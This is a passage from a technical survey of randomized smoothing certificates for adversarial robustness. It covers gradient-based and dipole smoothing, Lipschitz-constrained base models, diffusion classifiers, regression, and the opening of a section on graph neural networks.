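The minimisation over classifiers now requires $h$ to match both $f$'s vote share and the gradient of that vote share. For the Euclidean radius, it is enough to consider an attack directly against the gradient, because the certificate is weakest in that direction. Let $t$ be the position of a point along the attack direction, measured from $x$ in units of $\sigma$, and let $r=\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$. The likelihood ratio is then $e^{rt-r^2/2}$.

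In the standard proof the worst-case classifier answers $A$ wherever this ratio is below a constant. The gradient constraint weights each point by its position $t$, so the constant becomes a straight line:

$$e^{rt-r^2/2}\ \le\ \lambda_0+\lambda_1 t .$$

An exponential curve can lie below a sloping line only between the two points where they cross. The worst-case classifier therefore predicts $A$ only in the slab between two parallel planes, $t=a$ and $t=b$. A half-space is the special case with $a=-\infty$.

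Two equations fix the planes. With $\gamma=\sigma\|\nabla p(x)\|_2$, they are

$$\Phi(b)-\Phi(a)=p,\qquad \varphi(b)-\varphi(a)=\gamma .$$

The first gives the slab the right vote share. The second comes from integrating $t\varphi(t)$ between the planes, which gives the component of the gradient along the attack. After the attack the vote share is at least

$$\Phi(b-r)-\Phi(a-r),$$

and the certified radius is $\sigma$ times the $r$ at which this expression equals one half. The certificate is tight, because the slab itself loses its majority just beyond that radius.

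With $\sigma=1$, $p=0.8$ and a gradient of zero, the slab must be symmetric, with 10% of the noise beyond each plane, so the planes are at $\pm\Phi^{-1}(0.9)=\pm1.28$. The vote share is then at least 0.75 at distance 0.5 and at least 0.60 at distance 1, compared with 0.63 and 0.44 when the bound uses only $p$. The new bound falls to one half at distance 1.27, so the radius rises from 0.84 to 1.27. This is slightly less than the distance to the plane because a few noisy copies still fall beyond the other plane.

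If the gradient is 0.14, half its maximum, the planes are at 1.02 on the attacked side and 1.68 on the other, and the radius is 1.01. Halving the gradient from its maximum therefore gives less than half of the possible gain in radius. At the maximum, the far plane disappears and there is no gain.

The slope of $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, which cannot exceed $1/\sigma$, also shows the gain. The standard certificate assumes that $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ falls at this maximum rate from the start. If the gradient at $x$ is zero, the curve starts flat and needs some distance to steepen. Levine and colleagues conclude that Gaussian smoothing cannot produce every function that respects the slope limit, since a smoothed function can't change abruptly from flat to falling at the maximum rate.

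### Why the gain is small

The table gives the radius for $\sigma=1$ when the gradient is zero, the best case. The last column gives the standard radius for a classifier with half as many wrong votes.

| Vote share $p$ | Radius from $p$ alone | Radius with zero gradient | Radius from $p$ alone with half the wrong votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 1.27 | 1.28 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
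| 0.99 | 2.33 | 2.58 | 2.58 |

The relative gain in certified radius is large when the vote is close and shrinks to 11% at $p=0.99$. For confident predictions, a zero gradient increases the radius almost exactly as much as halving the share of wrong votes would.

The reason is that a zero gradient only requires the wrong answers around $x$ to balance, and the slab achieves this with two regions on opposite sides. An attacker can then move straight toward one region, which holds half of the wrong answers behind a flat boundary. In a real network, the wrong answers might be scattered in all directions, so that no single direction of attack would reach many of them, but the gradient would still be zero. Suppose that $f$ answers $A$ exactly inside a ball centered at $x$ in 100 dimensions, with $\sigma=1$ and $p=0.8$. The gradient is zero by symmetry, so the certified radius is 1.27, but the smoothed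 prediction remains $A$ up to a distance of about 3.5.

The certificate is tight, so no other proof using only the vote share and the gradient could give a stronger guarantee. Levine and colleagues therefore call this a "fundamental negative result", useful mainly for steering other researchers away from the approach. They are right about the Euclidean norm. On the Swiss roll, a two-dimensional test set in which two classes wind around each other, they found only marginal gains even with 100 million samples per point. The certified discs of the two classes almost touched along much of the boundary, so the standard certificates were already nearly exact there. The gains were noticeable only for points in the middle of a class surrounded by the other one, where the vote share is near a peak and its gradient is small.

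The certificate checks only whether $A$ keeps more than half of the votes. With several classes, one could also use the gradients of the other classes to bound how fast their vote shares can rise. Checking only the runner-up would not be enough, because a class with fewer votes but a steeper gradient might overtake $A$ sooner. Every class would then need its own gradient estimate, and the result might no longer be tight, since the worst cases for different classes may not be able to occur together.

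### Attacks that cannot follow the gradient

The Euclidean radius depends only on the weakest direction. Mohapatra and colleagues instead computed the whole certified region, meaning every $\delta$ for which the minimisation still leaves $A$ with a majority. This region is a ball when only the vote share is known, and adding the gradient elongates it. The elongated region is convex and symmetric around the gradient's axis, and it reaches furthest in the direction in which the vote share rises. For attacks at an angle to the gradient, the worst-case region changes from a slab to a region bounded by an exponential curve in the plane spanned by the attack and the gradient.

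In this setting a large gradient is more useful than a small one. If the gradient is as large as possible, the only classifier that fits the data is the half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to the gradient. The certified region is then everything on the input's side of that boundary, which is where the smoothed classifier predicts $A$. The region therefore grows from a ball to a half-space, although the Euclidean radius stays the same. With $p=0.8$ and $\sigma=1$, an attack at 60 degrees to the direction of steepest descent must travel 1.68 instead of 0.84, and one at a right angle never succeeds.

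This matters when the attacker cannot move freely, as under the $\ell_1$ norm, where the budget limits the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. The $\ell_1$ ball of radius $R$ is the convex hull of its corners, the points reached by changing one coordinate by $R$ in either direction. Because the certified region is also convex, it contains the ball if it contains these corners. The corner furthest against the gradient changes the coordinate where the gradient is largest in absolute value. For a given $R$, how far this corner lies against the gradient depends only on $\|\nabla p\|_\infty$ and $\|\nabla p\|_2$. If the gradient is spread over many pixels, no corner lies far against it.

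For a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 that weights all 3,072 input values equally, the vote share alone certifies an $\ell_1$ radius equal to the Euclidean one, which is 0.84 in the example. The true $\ell_1$ distance to the boundary is $\sqrt{3072}$ times as large, or about 47, and the gradient certifies all of it.

An attacker who can change only the red channel of an image can exploit only the red part of the gradient. If the gradient has the same $\ell_2$ norm in each of the three channels, the certified radius for the linear classifier grows by a factor of $\sqrt3$, from 0.84 to 1.46. Mohapatra and colleagues give formulas for the certified radius against attacks restricted to any such subspace, under the $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms.

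### Why all derivatives together do not give a practical method

Since one derivative helps so little in the Euclidean case, one could add more. Second derivatives, for instance, would distinguish the slab from the ball in 100 dimensions, because the vote share curves downward along only one direction in the slab but equally along all directions in the ball. Each derivative of $p$ is an average of the votes weighted by a polynomial in the noise vector, which has degree one for the gradient. Mohapatra and colleagues base their argument against the impossibility results on a theorem that, under Gaussian noise, the Taylor series built from all the derivatives at $x$ converges to $p$ at every distance from $x$. With all of these derivatives known, the minimisation has only one possible outcome, and the certified region is the exact region where $A$ keeps a majority.

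The theorem gives no rate at which the certificate improves with each added order, and the number of derivatives to estimate grows rapidly. For a CIFAR-10 image, there are 3,072 first derivatives, 4.7 million distinct second derivatives and 4.8 billion distinct third derivatives. Low orders may not be enough, because successive terms in the bound that proves convergence are guaranteed to shrink only once the order exceeds roughly $4R^2/\sigma^2$, where $R$ is the largest change to any coordinate. For $R=2\sigma$, this threshold is about 16.

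A further objection is that knowing every derivative at $x$ amounts to knowing the vote share at every attacked input. Anyone can estimate the vote share at one attacked input by sampling there, but certification is hard because there are infinitely many such inputs, and the theorem restates this difficulty. It shows that the votes can in principle determine the exact answer, but not that a feasible number of samples comes close to it. Mohapatra and colleagues describe their first-order method as only a proof of concept, and suggest that later work should look for the most useful local information for each type of attack.

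### Estimating the length of the gradient

Estimating even the first derivatives one by one takes many samples, because a Gaussian noise vector in $d$ dimensions has length close to $\sigma\sqrt d$, while the gradient term estimated from it has length at most $0.4\sigma$. Mohapatra and colleagues estimate that the full gradient vector would need 10 billion samples for CIFAR-10 and nearly a trillion for ImageNet.

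The certificates need only norms of the gradient, but the norm of a noisy average is a poor estimate because the errors in all coordinates add to its length. For a CIFAR-10 image with $\sigma=1$, $p=0.8$ and 100,000 samples, the error has a typical length of 0.16, while the true gradient's length cannot exceed 0.28. For an ImageNet photograph, the error's typical length is 1.1.

Levine and colleagues avoid this bias by grouping the noisy copies into independent pairs. They record the dot product of the two noise vectors if both copies in a pair get the label $A$, and zero otherwise. The average of these values is an unbiased estimate of $\sigma^4\|\nabla p\|_2^2$ because the errors in two independent vectors cancel on average.

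The certificate then needs an upper confidence bound on the norm. A larger gradient gives a smaller radius, so an overestimate is safe, while an underestimate could certify too much. (The main text of the paper asks for a lower bound at this point, evidently a slip, as the theorem that follows supplies an upper one.) With $n$ pairs, the upper bound on $\gamma^2$ lies above the estimate by

$$4\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(1/\eta)}{n}},$$

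where $\eta$ is the permitted chance of error. To keep this margin fixed, the number of samples must grow in proportion to $d$.

The effect is severe even for tiny images. Suppose $d=49$, $p=0.8$, the true gradient and its estimate are both zero, and $\eta=0.0005$, half the usual error allowance. With a million samples, the upper bound on $\gamma$ is 0.33. No classifier with $p=0.8$ has a gradient above 0.28, so this bound doesn't help and the radius stays at 0.84. With 10 million samples, the bound falls to 0.19 and the radius rises to 0.95. With 100 million, the bound is 0.10 and the radius is 1.07, still well short of the 1.27 possible if the gradient were known exactly.

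The estimator of Mohapatra and colleagues needs far fewer samples. They subtract one half from every vote, which leaves the mean of noise times vote unchanged but reduces its variance. They then split the samples into two halves, average the noise-times-vote vectors within each half, and take the dot product of the two averages. Averaging before multiplying reduces the noise in both vectors, so the required number of samples grows only with $\sqrt d$. For a zero gradient on CIFAR-10 and 200,000 samples, their formula gives an upper bound on $\gamma$ of about 0.04, while the estimator based on separate pairs gives a useless bound of 1.4.

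The largest component, which the $\ell_1$ certificate needs, is easier still to estimate, because its error grows only with $\sqrt{\log d}$. The $\ell_\infty$ certificate is harder because its weakest direction changes every coordinate by the same amount. It therefore depends on the sum of the absolute values of all gradient components, and estimating that sum again takes a number of samples proportional to $d$. Mohapatra and colleagues consider this impractical and instead divide the Euclidean radius by $\sqrt d$.

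### Dipole smoothing

Levine and colleagues avoid the dependence on dimension in another way. Their Gaussian dipole smoothing evaluates the base classifier at both $x+\varepsilon$ and $x-\varepsilon$. If the classifier mislabels both points, the two errors lie in opposite directions from $x$, so an attacker who moves towards one moves away from the other.

The method records two proportions. $C^S$ is the probability that both copies get the label $A$, and $C^N$ is the probability that $x+\varepsilon$ gets it but $x-\varepsilon$ does not. Together they make up the vote share, $p=C^S+C^N$. The worst case treats the two parts separately. The points where $f$ answers $A$ on both sides form a set that is symmetric around $x$, so the worst arrangement for them is a centred slab. The remaining $A$ points are under no such restriction and go where they help least after the attack, in a half-space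 on the side away from it. With $r=\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$ as before, the vote share after the attack is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(C^N)-r\right)+\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\big(\tfrac{1+C^S}{2}\big)-r\right)-\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\big(\tfrac{1-C^S}{2}\big)-r\right).$$

The first term comes from the half-space, and the other two from the slab.

Let $\sigma=1$ and $p=0.8$ again. If $f$ is a half-space, the opposite of a wrong copy is always right, so $C^S=0.6$ and $C^N=0.2$. The two regions then join into the old half-space, and the radius stays at 0.84. If wrong copies always occur in opposite pairs, $C^N=0$ and the radius is 1.27, the same as for a zero gradient. If the labels of the two copies are independent, $C^S=0.64$ and the radius is 0.90, a gain of about 7% over 0.84.

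Both quantities are proportions, and their confidence bounds do not depend on the dimension. However, $N$ evaluations now provide only $N/2$ independent observations, and the two bounds must share the permitted chance of error.

### What the experiments found

Levine and colleagues had to shrink the MNIST digits to $7\times7$ pixels to test second-order smoothing on images. They compared second-order smoothing with the standard certificate at the same number of samples, from 100,000 to 100 million per image, with $\sigma=0.25$. Gains were significant only from 10 million samples up, as the size of the confidence bound suggests. When they reduced the images further, to 10 numbers each, there was a marginal benefit at one million samples. Lower noise made the gains smaller because it raised the vote shares, and the gradient adds little when vote shares are high.

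Dipole smoothing helped many of the $7\times7$ images at smaller sample counts, and it was the only one of their two methods that they ran on full-size images. It helped on CIFAR-10 with 100,000 samples at noise levels of 0.25 and above, and it gave modest improvements on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with a million. These larger runs covered only 100 test images per data set. The improvements were mainly for images with small radii. Images with large radii lost a little, typically less than 1%, because their certificates depend mostly on how precisely the vote share is known. On ImageNet with $\sigma=0.5$ and 100,000 samples, the method seemed to do worse than the standard certificate because the software rounded radii to three digits, which exaggerated a tiny loss for the many images on which every vote was correct.

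Mohapatra and colleagues reused the networks of Cohen and colleagues, with 200,000 samples per image for CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million for ImageNet. On both data sets, using the gradient raised the Euclidean certified accuracy only marginally, but it significantly improved certified accuracy against $\ell_1$ attacks and against Euclidean attacks on the red channel. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10, they needed 4 million samples to show a small improvement.

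Estimation error cannot fully explain the marginal Euclidean gains, since at these sample counts the estimator is precise enough to detect a small gradient. The $\ell_1$ radii grew much more than the Euclidean radii, which suggests that the gradients at typical test images are sizeable and that the networks resemble half-spaces more than slabs around these images. If the gradients had been close to zero, the certified regions would have been nearly round, and both radii would have grown by the same amount. Mohapatra and colleagues likewise attribute the small Euclidean gain to certificates that were already near the optimum.

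Most of their gains occurred at small radii. They suspected that wide confidence intervals were limiting the gains at larger radii, so they recalculated the ImageNet certificates as if the same measurements had come from up to 6.4 million samples. The improvement then extended to larger radii, but not to the largest.

Smoothing with uniform noise certifies more images against $\ell_1$ attacks than Gaussian smoothing does, even when the Gaussian certificate uses the gradient. But uniform noise performs poorly against Euclidean attacks, so the gradient certificate is preferable mainly when one model has to withstand both kinds of attack.

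Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023), in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, judge that computing local information greatly increases the computation in an already demanding procedure, for limited gains. This is fair for Euclidean certificates, although the extra computation comes from the number of samples, not from the gradient calculation, which reuses votes the certifier needs anyway. At the speed Cohen and colleagues reported for ImageNet, 1.25 million samples would take about 23 minutes per image. The $\ell_1$ and single-channel certificates gain much more from the same samples.

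### Gradients in regression

The idea has found a new use in regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, smooth a base function $f$ by averaging its outputs under Gaussian noise. They certify a radius within which the smoothed output $g$ moves by no more than a chosen tolerance. A single share of votes no longer describes the base function, so they use the variance $C$ of its outputs under the noise. From the variance alone, the certified radius for a tolerance $\tau$ is

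$$R=\sigma\sqrt{\ln\!\left(1+\tau^2/C\right)} .$$

If the certifier also knows the norm $G$ of the gradient of $g$, the largest possible shift at distance $R$ becomes

$$\sqrt{C-\sigma^2G^2}\,\sqrt{e^{R^2/\sigma^2}-1-R^2/\sigma^2}\;+\;RG .$$

The last term is the shift that the measured slope would cause on its own. The rest accounts for the output variation that the slope does not explain. As in classification, the worst attack runs along the gradient's axis, so the certificate needs only the gradient's norm. The worst-case function is again built from an exponential and a straight line, but here it is their weighted sum because the output can take any value rather than only $A$ or not $A$.

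A large gradient can increase the certified radius here, even in the Euclidean norm. With $\sigma$, $C$ and $\tau$ all equal to 1, the variance alone certifies a radius of 0.83. A zero gradient raises it to 1.07. The largest gradient norm compatible with the variance, $G=1$, forces the base function to be linear and gives a radius of 1.00. At $G=0.83$, the gradient adds nothing. An upper confidence bound on the norm is therefore not automatically safe, as it is in classification, because the true value might lie below the bound and give a smaller radius. A valid certificate must use the least favourable value in a confidence interval.

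Zhang and Frank tested the method on predicting the rotation angle of MNIST digits. They report that using the gradient gave significantly larger radii than using the variance alone or $\alpha$-smoothing, the best earlier method. The comparison with $\alpha$-smoothing does not isolate the effect of the gradient, because that method also records only how often the base model's output falls within an acceptable range, and its guarantee is centred on the base model's output. The new guarantee is centred on the smoothed prediction that a user would receive.

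## A known Lipschitz constant of the base classifier

Gradient certificates measure how steeply the vote share changes at one input. A Lipschitz constant limits how steeply the base model's own output can change. A function $F$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if

$$|F(x)-F(x')|\le L\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

for every pair of inputs. If the inequality holds only for pairs inside some region, the constant is local to that region. Unlike the smoothed gradient, a valid $L$ cannot be estimated from votes. It has to come from the model's weights or design, so it is white-box knowledge.

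A classifier that returns only labels has no finite Lipschitz constant, because its output jumps at the decision boundary. The methods in this section therefore smooth a score instead of a label. Let $F(x)$, between 0 and 1, be the probability that the base model assigns to class $A$, and let $p(x)$ now be the average of $F(x+\varepsilon)$ over the noise. The standard radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ holds for average scores as well as for vote shares.

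For a linear layer, $L$ is the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector, and multiplying the constants of successive layers gives a valid bound for the whole network. According to Brau and colleagues, the most common design keeps every layer's constant at 1. In their example of one CIFAR-10 image, the winning class in an ordinary network led by 10.2 points, but the lead vanished within a distance of about 0.07. A network with constant 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 around the same image.

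### From a step to a ramp

The worst-case classifier for the standard radius jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary of a half-space, which any finite $L$ rules out. The steepest function that remains is a ramp that stays at 0 up to some position $s_0$, rises at rate $L$ over a distance of $1/L$, and then stays at 1.

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) proves this with tools from control theory, but a shorter argument also works. Only one direction matters, because averaging $F$ over all the others leaves a function that still has constant $L$. Let $s$ be the position along that direction, measured from $x$. The slope of the smoothed score is proportional to the average of $s$ times the score, so it is largest when high scores lie as far to the right as possible. Consider any other admissible function with the same average score as the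 ramp. Since the ramp already rises at the maximum rate, the other function can cross it only once, and must lie above it to the left of the crossing and below it to the right. The average of $s$ times the score is therefore no larger for this function than for the ramp, and neither is the smoothed slope.

The smoothed slope of the ramp is also easy to read. It equals $L$ times the share of noisy copies that land on the rising part:

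$$L\,\Pr[\,s_0<s<s_0+1/L\,],\qquad s\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

With $L=4$ and $p=0.5$, the rising part is 0.25 wide and centred on $x$. When $\sigma=0.12$, about 70% of the copies land on the rising part, so the smoothed slope is at most $4\times0.702\approx2.81$. Without the Lipschitz constant, the limit would be $0.399/\sigma\approx3.32$. When $\sigma=0.5$, only about 20% of the copies land there, and the limit is 0.79 with the Lipschitz constant and 0.80 without it.

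### Why the gain fades as the noise grows

The slope limit applies everywhere along the attacker's path, so no admissible score can fall faster than the ramp's own. The ramp's average score reaches one half when the centre of the noise reaches the middle of the ramp. The distance from $x$ to that midpoint is therefore a valid radius, and the largest one that $p$ and a global $L$ can support. For $L=4$, the values are:

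| Noise $\sigma$ | Largest slope at $p=0.5$: any $F$ | With $L=4$ | Radius at $p=0.8$: any $F$ | With $L=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 3.32 | 2.81 | 0.101 | 0.119 |
| 0.25 | 1.60 | 1.53 | 0.210 | 0.219 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.421 | 0.425 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.842 | 0.844 |

The radius grows by 18% at the lowest noise level and by 1% at $\sigma=0.5$. Averaging a step over uniform noise of width $1/L$, which has variance $1/(12L^2)$, produces a ramp. Smoothing a ramp is thus like smoothing a step with total variance $\sigma^2+1/(12L^2)$. For $L=4$ the second term is 0.005, which is a third of $\sigma^2$ at $\sigma=0.12$ but only 2% of it at $\sigma=0.5$, so the difference between a step and a ramp hardly matters under heavy noise.

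The gain is therefore largest where smoothing alone certifies the smallest radii. At equal $p$, raising $\sigma$ from 0.12 to 0.5 would quadruple the radius, far more than the 18% that $L=4$ adds at $\sigma=0.12$. Knowing $L$ is useful mainly when heavier noise would reduce accuracy too much.

### The gap between certified and measured robustness

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a model's true accuracy under attack, and accuracy against a particular attack is an upper bound. The two bounds are often far apart for smoothed classifiers. Delattre and colleagues propose that part of the gap comes from ignoring the smoothness of the base model.

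Their certificate replaces the usual slope limit of $1/\sigma$ for $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ with the largest slope $K$ that the ramp permits within a distance $\rho$ of the input. The radius becomes

$$R=\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{K}.$$

At $\sigma=0.12$, $L=4$ and $p=0.5$, $K$ is 7.0 instead of 8.3. A second version compares $A$ with the runner-up and gives each class its own $K$. As confidence or noise increases, the ratio of each radius to its standard counterpart approaches 1, so Delattre and colleagues expect mainly uncertain predictions to benefit.

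They tested the second version on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with LiResNet, a network designed to have a small Lipschitz constant. They trained it with noise of 0.5, smoothed it with noise of 0.12, and drew 10,000 samples per image. For the upper bound, they attacked with 40 steps of projected gradient descent, each of which moves the input slightly in the direction that most increases the error. The adjusted certified accuracy was closer than the standard one to the accuracy under attack, but a gap remained. They concede that the attack should have targeted the smoothed classifier directly, so the measured robustness is probably slightly too high.

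The adjusted curve is an approximation, not a certificate. One reason they give is that they set $\rho=0$, so they computed $K$ only at the input. With a valid $L$, this would be a minor problem. In the example, the permitted slope is 7.1 at $p=0.8$ and 7.0 at $p=0.5$, so the bound at the input also holds along the path to the boundary.

The more serious difficulty is finding a valid $L$. Delattre and colleagues estimated local constants by searching for steep places within a distance of 0.15 of each input, and compared them with the product of the layers' constants:

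| Network | Training noise | Local estimate | Product over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 0 | 22 | 37 |
| LiResNet | 0.5 | 4.8 | 6 |
| ResNet-110 | 0 | 235 | 23 billion |
| ResNet-110 | 0.5 | 19 | 9.7 billion |

A search can miss the steepest point, so the local estimates may be too low. Even an exact local constant would not be enough, because the ramp argument requires the limit to hold wherever the noisy copies land. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, noise with $\sigma=0.12$ has a typical length of 6.7, more than 40 times the radius of the search.

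The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a valid bound everywhere, but for ResNet-110, a standard image classifier, it allows the output to rise from 0 to 1 within a ten-billionth of a unit, which is indistinguishable from a step. For the noise-trained LiResNet the product is 6, which increases the radius by at most 8% at $\sigma=0.12$. With the value of 4 that Delattre and colleagues use for illustration, the limit is 18%. Smoothness of the base model may well explain more of the gap than these figures suggest, since real networks are probably much smoother along most noisy directions than their worst-case constants, but nobody can yet use that smoothness in a proof for an ordinary network.

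Sampling error also contributes to the gap. To compare $A$ with the runner-up, the certifier usually needs a confidence bound for every class, so on ImageNet each bound gets only a thousandth of the permitted chance of error. Delattre and colleagues merge the unlikely classes into one, which leaves three to five bounds. This requires no knowledge of the model, and it helped in intermediate cases where neither of the usual methods was best. They report that sampling error does not fully explain the gap either.

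### Fewer samples through lower variance

A smooth base model also makes $p$ easier to estimate. This is the starting point of Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*. The Gaussian Poincaré inequality bounds the variance of a function of Gaussian noise by its average squared slope:

$$\operatorname{Var}[F(x+\varepsilon)]\ \le\ \sigma^2\,\mathbb E\,\|\nabla F(x+\varepsilon)\|_2^2\ \le\ \sigma^2L^2 .$$

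If the score changes little over the distances that the noise covers, all the noisy copies get similar scores, and a few are enough to estimate the average. Averaging labels can take many more copies, because a score that varies only slightly around the decision threshold turns into votes of 0 and 1, whose variance can be as high as 0.25, the largest possible.

To benefit from low variance, the confidence bound must take it into account. The Clopper–Pearson bound applies only to votes, so Delattre and colleagues use the empirical Bernstein inequality. With $n$ samples, measured variance $S$ and permitted chance of error $\alpha$, it places the true average within

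$$\sqrt{\frac{2S\ln(2/\alpha)}{n}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\alpha)}{3(n-1)}$$

of the measured one. Suppose 10,000 scores average 0.8 with a variance of 0.01, which the Poincaré inequality guarantees if $\sigma L\le0.1$. With $\alpha=0.001$, the margin is 0.006. For 10,000 votes of which 80% are for $A$, the Clopper–Pearson margin is 0.013, and matching the smaller one would take nearly 50,000 votes.

The procedure never uses the Lipschitz constant, though the constant explains why the variance might be low. The Bernstein bound uses the measured variance and holds for any model that returns scores, so this part of the method is not gray-box in the sense used here. The Poincaré bound does use the Lipschitz constant, but it is often too loose to help. For $L=4$ and $\sigma=0.12$, it bounds the variance by 0.23, barely below the maximum of 0.25.

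Soft scores also have a drawback. Softmax, the usual way to turn a network's raw outputs into probabilities, gives some probability to the losing classes, which lowers $p$ and reduces the lead over the runner-up. Delattre and colleagues therefore choose the conversion separately for each input. They try softmax, a sparser alternative and plain voting at 50 settings of a parameter that controls how sharp the scores are. They use a small first sample to pick the combination with the largest estimated radius, then draw fresh samples to certify it.

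They applied this to a system by Carlini and coauthors, which removes the noise from each copy with a diffusion model before classifying it. On CIFAR-10 with 100,000 samples, certified accuracy rose from 58.3% to 60.2% at radius 0.5 and from 29.9% to 32.4% at radius 1. On ImageNet with 10,000 samples, it rose from 51.6% to 53.9% at radius 1 but stayed at 36.0% at radius 1.5. The gains are modest, but they need no retraining and almost no extra time.

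Choosing the conversion separately for each input weakens the guarantee. The certificate at $x$ covers the smoothed classifier that uses the conversion selected at $x$. At an attacked input, the procedure might select a different conversion and so run a smoothed classifier that the certificate doesn't cover. Using one conversion for all inputs would remove this problem but would probably lose some of the gain.

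### Diffusion classifiers

For some models, the design implies a Lipschitz constant without restrictions on the weights. A diffusion classifier, for example, assigns labels using a diffusion model, which learns to reconstruct images from noisy versions. The classifier adds Gaussian noise of many strengths to the input, has the model reconstruct the image given each possible class label, and predicts the class with the smallest average error.

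Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) observe in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* that these averages over Gaussian noise already smooth the model. The reconstruction network may be arbitrarily steep, but its outputs lie in a fixed range, so the average can change only at a limited rate. They derive from this a Lipschitz constant for the class probabilities that depends on the noise levels and their weights and does not grow with the number of pixels.

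The certified radii are small because a constant slope limit allows for the winning probability falling, and the runner-up's rising, at the maximum rate all the way to the boundary. The lead cannot exceed 1, so the radius cannot exceed $1/(2L)$, which is 0.39 for the diffusion classifier. The average radius in tests was 0.156, far less than the robustness that attacks on such classifiers had suggested. Ordinary smoothing would also be capped, at 1.25 for $\sigma=1$, if it used only the largest slope of $p$. It has no such cap because $p$ must flatten as it approaches 1, and the slope limit on $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ accounts for this.

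Chen and colleagues therefore added randomized smoothing on top, which required a new version of the classifier that can label noisy images. With 10,000 samples per image and no extra training data, the smoothed classifier certified 82.2% of 512 CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5 and 54.5% at 0.75. The best earlier method was 4 to 6 points lower at these radii, even though it used extra data. Certification takes at least 100 million network evaluations per image. The results show that diffusion models make good base classifiers for smoothing, but they are not evidence for Lipschitz-adjusted radii, because the certificates use only the votes and not the Lipschitz constant.

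### Whether a Lipschitz base model defeats the purpose

In 2020, Levine and colleagues rejected the idea of using Lipschitz-constrained base classifiers to make gradient estimates reliable, because it "would defeat the purpose" of randomized smoothing. If the method requires a known Lipschitz constant $L$, it no longer works with arbitrary networks. Anyone who knows $L$ can also certify $F$ directly. If $F(x)$ exceeds one half, the prediction cannot change within a distance of $(F(x)-\tfrac12)/L$ from $x$. This takes a single run of the network, and the guarantee is certain instead of probabilistic.

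Smoothing can still add information when a Lipschitz constant is known, because it samples the score away from $x$. With $L=4$, the direct certificate cannot exceed 0.125 even if $F(x)=1$, since the score might start to fall immediately. If the average score under noise with standard deviation 0.12 is 0.99, then $F$ must stay high over a wide region. The standard radius is then 0.279, and the ramp raises it to 0.322. Both radii apply to the smoothed classifier, not to $F$.

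Delattre et al. (2023) measure how much combining the two kinds of limit helps. The smoothed slope can exceed neither $L$ nor $0.399/\sigma$. When one of these limits is much smaller than the other, the larger one adds almost nothing. Combining them helps most when they are equal, which for $L=4$ is at $\sigma=0.10$. The ramp then limits the slope to 3.16 instead of 4, a 21% reduction that makes certificates based on the largest slope about 26% larger.

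The experiment used CIFAR-10 and a network whose Lipschitz constant was fixed at 5, with 10,000 samples per image. At radius 0.25, certified accuracy was 27.2% for the network alone, 28.2% for smoothing alone and 39.1% with the combined limit. At radius 0.5, the figures were 9.2%, 0% and 13.5%. All three certificates divide the winning class's lead by a constant slope, so the figures for smoothing alone understate what it achieves with the usual formula.

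The improvement at radius 0.25 is also too large for the tighter slope limit alone to explain. If the new limit only makes each radius 26% larger, an image certified at 0.25 must have had a radius of nearly 0.20 before. But smoothing alone certified only 32.0% of the images at radius 0.19, well below the 39.1% certified at 0.25 with the new limit.

In their 2026 review of Lipschitz networks, Brau and colleagues treat smoothing and Lipschitz design as two ways to obtain the same property. Smoothing gives $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ a Lipschitz constant of $1/\sigma$ for any base model. The difference between the transformed scores of the winner and the runner-up therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most $2/\sigma$, and dividing the difference by this constant gives exactly the runner-up radius of Cohen and colleagues. In this view, Levine and colleagues object to imposing the same kind of constraint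 twice. The ramp calculation supports their objection for heavy noise, where the second constraint adds almost nothing, but not for the narrow range in which $1/L$ is comparable to $\sigma$.

The review also shows that few usable constants are available. Standard attention layers, the central component of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer with modified attention at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Smoothing alone does not require a known constant, and the system by Carlini and coauthors includes a transformer.

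Even where a constant exists, software can compute it incorrectly. A common algorithm for computing a layer's constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives an underestimate and inflates every radius derived from it. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and coauthors found exploitable errors in a published certifier for Lipschitz networks. In one demonstration, it certified a model as robust at radius 1.58 on 98.42% of the MNIST test images, but attacks within that distance succeeded on too many images for that to be true.

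## Intercepting messages in a graph neural network

Few networks have a usable Lipschitz constant, but the designer of a message-passing network knows which nodes can influence a prediction, and along which edges. Scholten and colleagues use this knowledge to strengthen randomized smoothing. Their noise randomly cuts the routes by which an attacker's features could reach the node being classified. The certificate depends on the probability that at least one route stays open, which the certifier can calculate from the graph.

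### An attacker who controls whole nodes

The attacker controls up to $\rho$ nodes, such as a few hijacked accounts in a social network. After training, the attacker can replace all the features of these nodes with anything, but cannot change the edges. The certifier does not know which nodes the attacker controls, so the guarantee has to cover every choice of $\rho$ nodes. The black-box certificate for binary data assumes a much weaker attacker, who can change only a limited number of individual entries. Here, the attacker can change all 2,879 binary features of a Cora-ML node at once.

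The smoothing combines two independent kinds of noise. It deletes each edge with probability $p_d$ and ablates each node with probability $p_a$, replacing all the node's features with a learned token. Deleting an edge blocks every message along it, in all layers. Ablating a node hides only its own features, and it still passes on messages from its neighbours. The features of the target node $v$, the node being classified, reach the prediction without crossing any edge, so only ablation can hide them.

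### Why the vote can shift only as far as messages arrive

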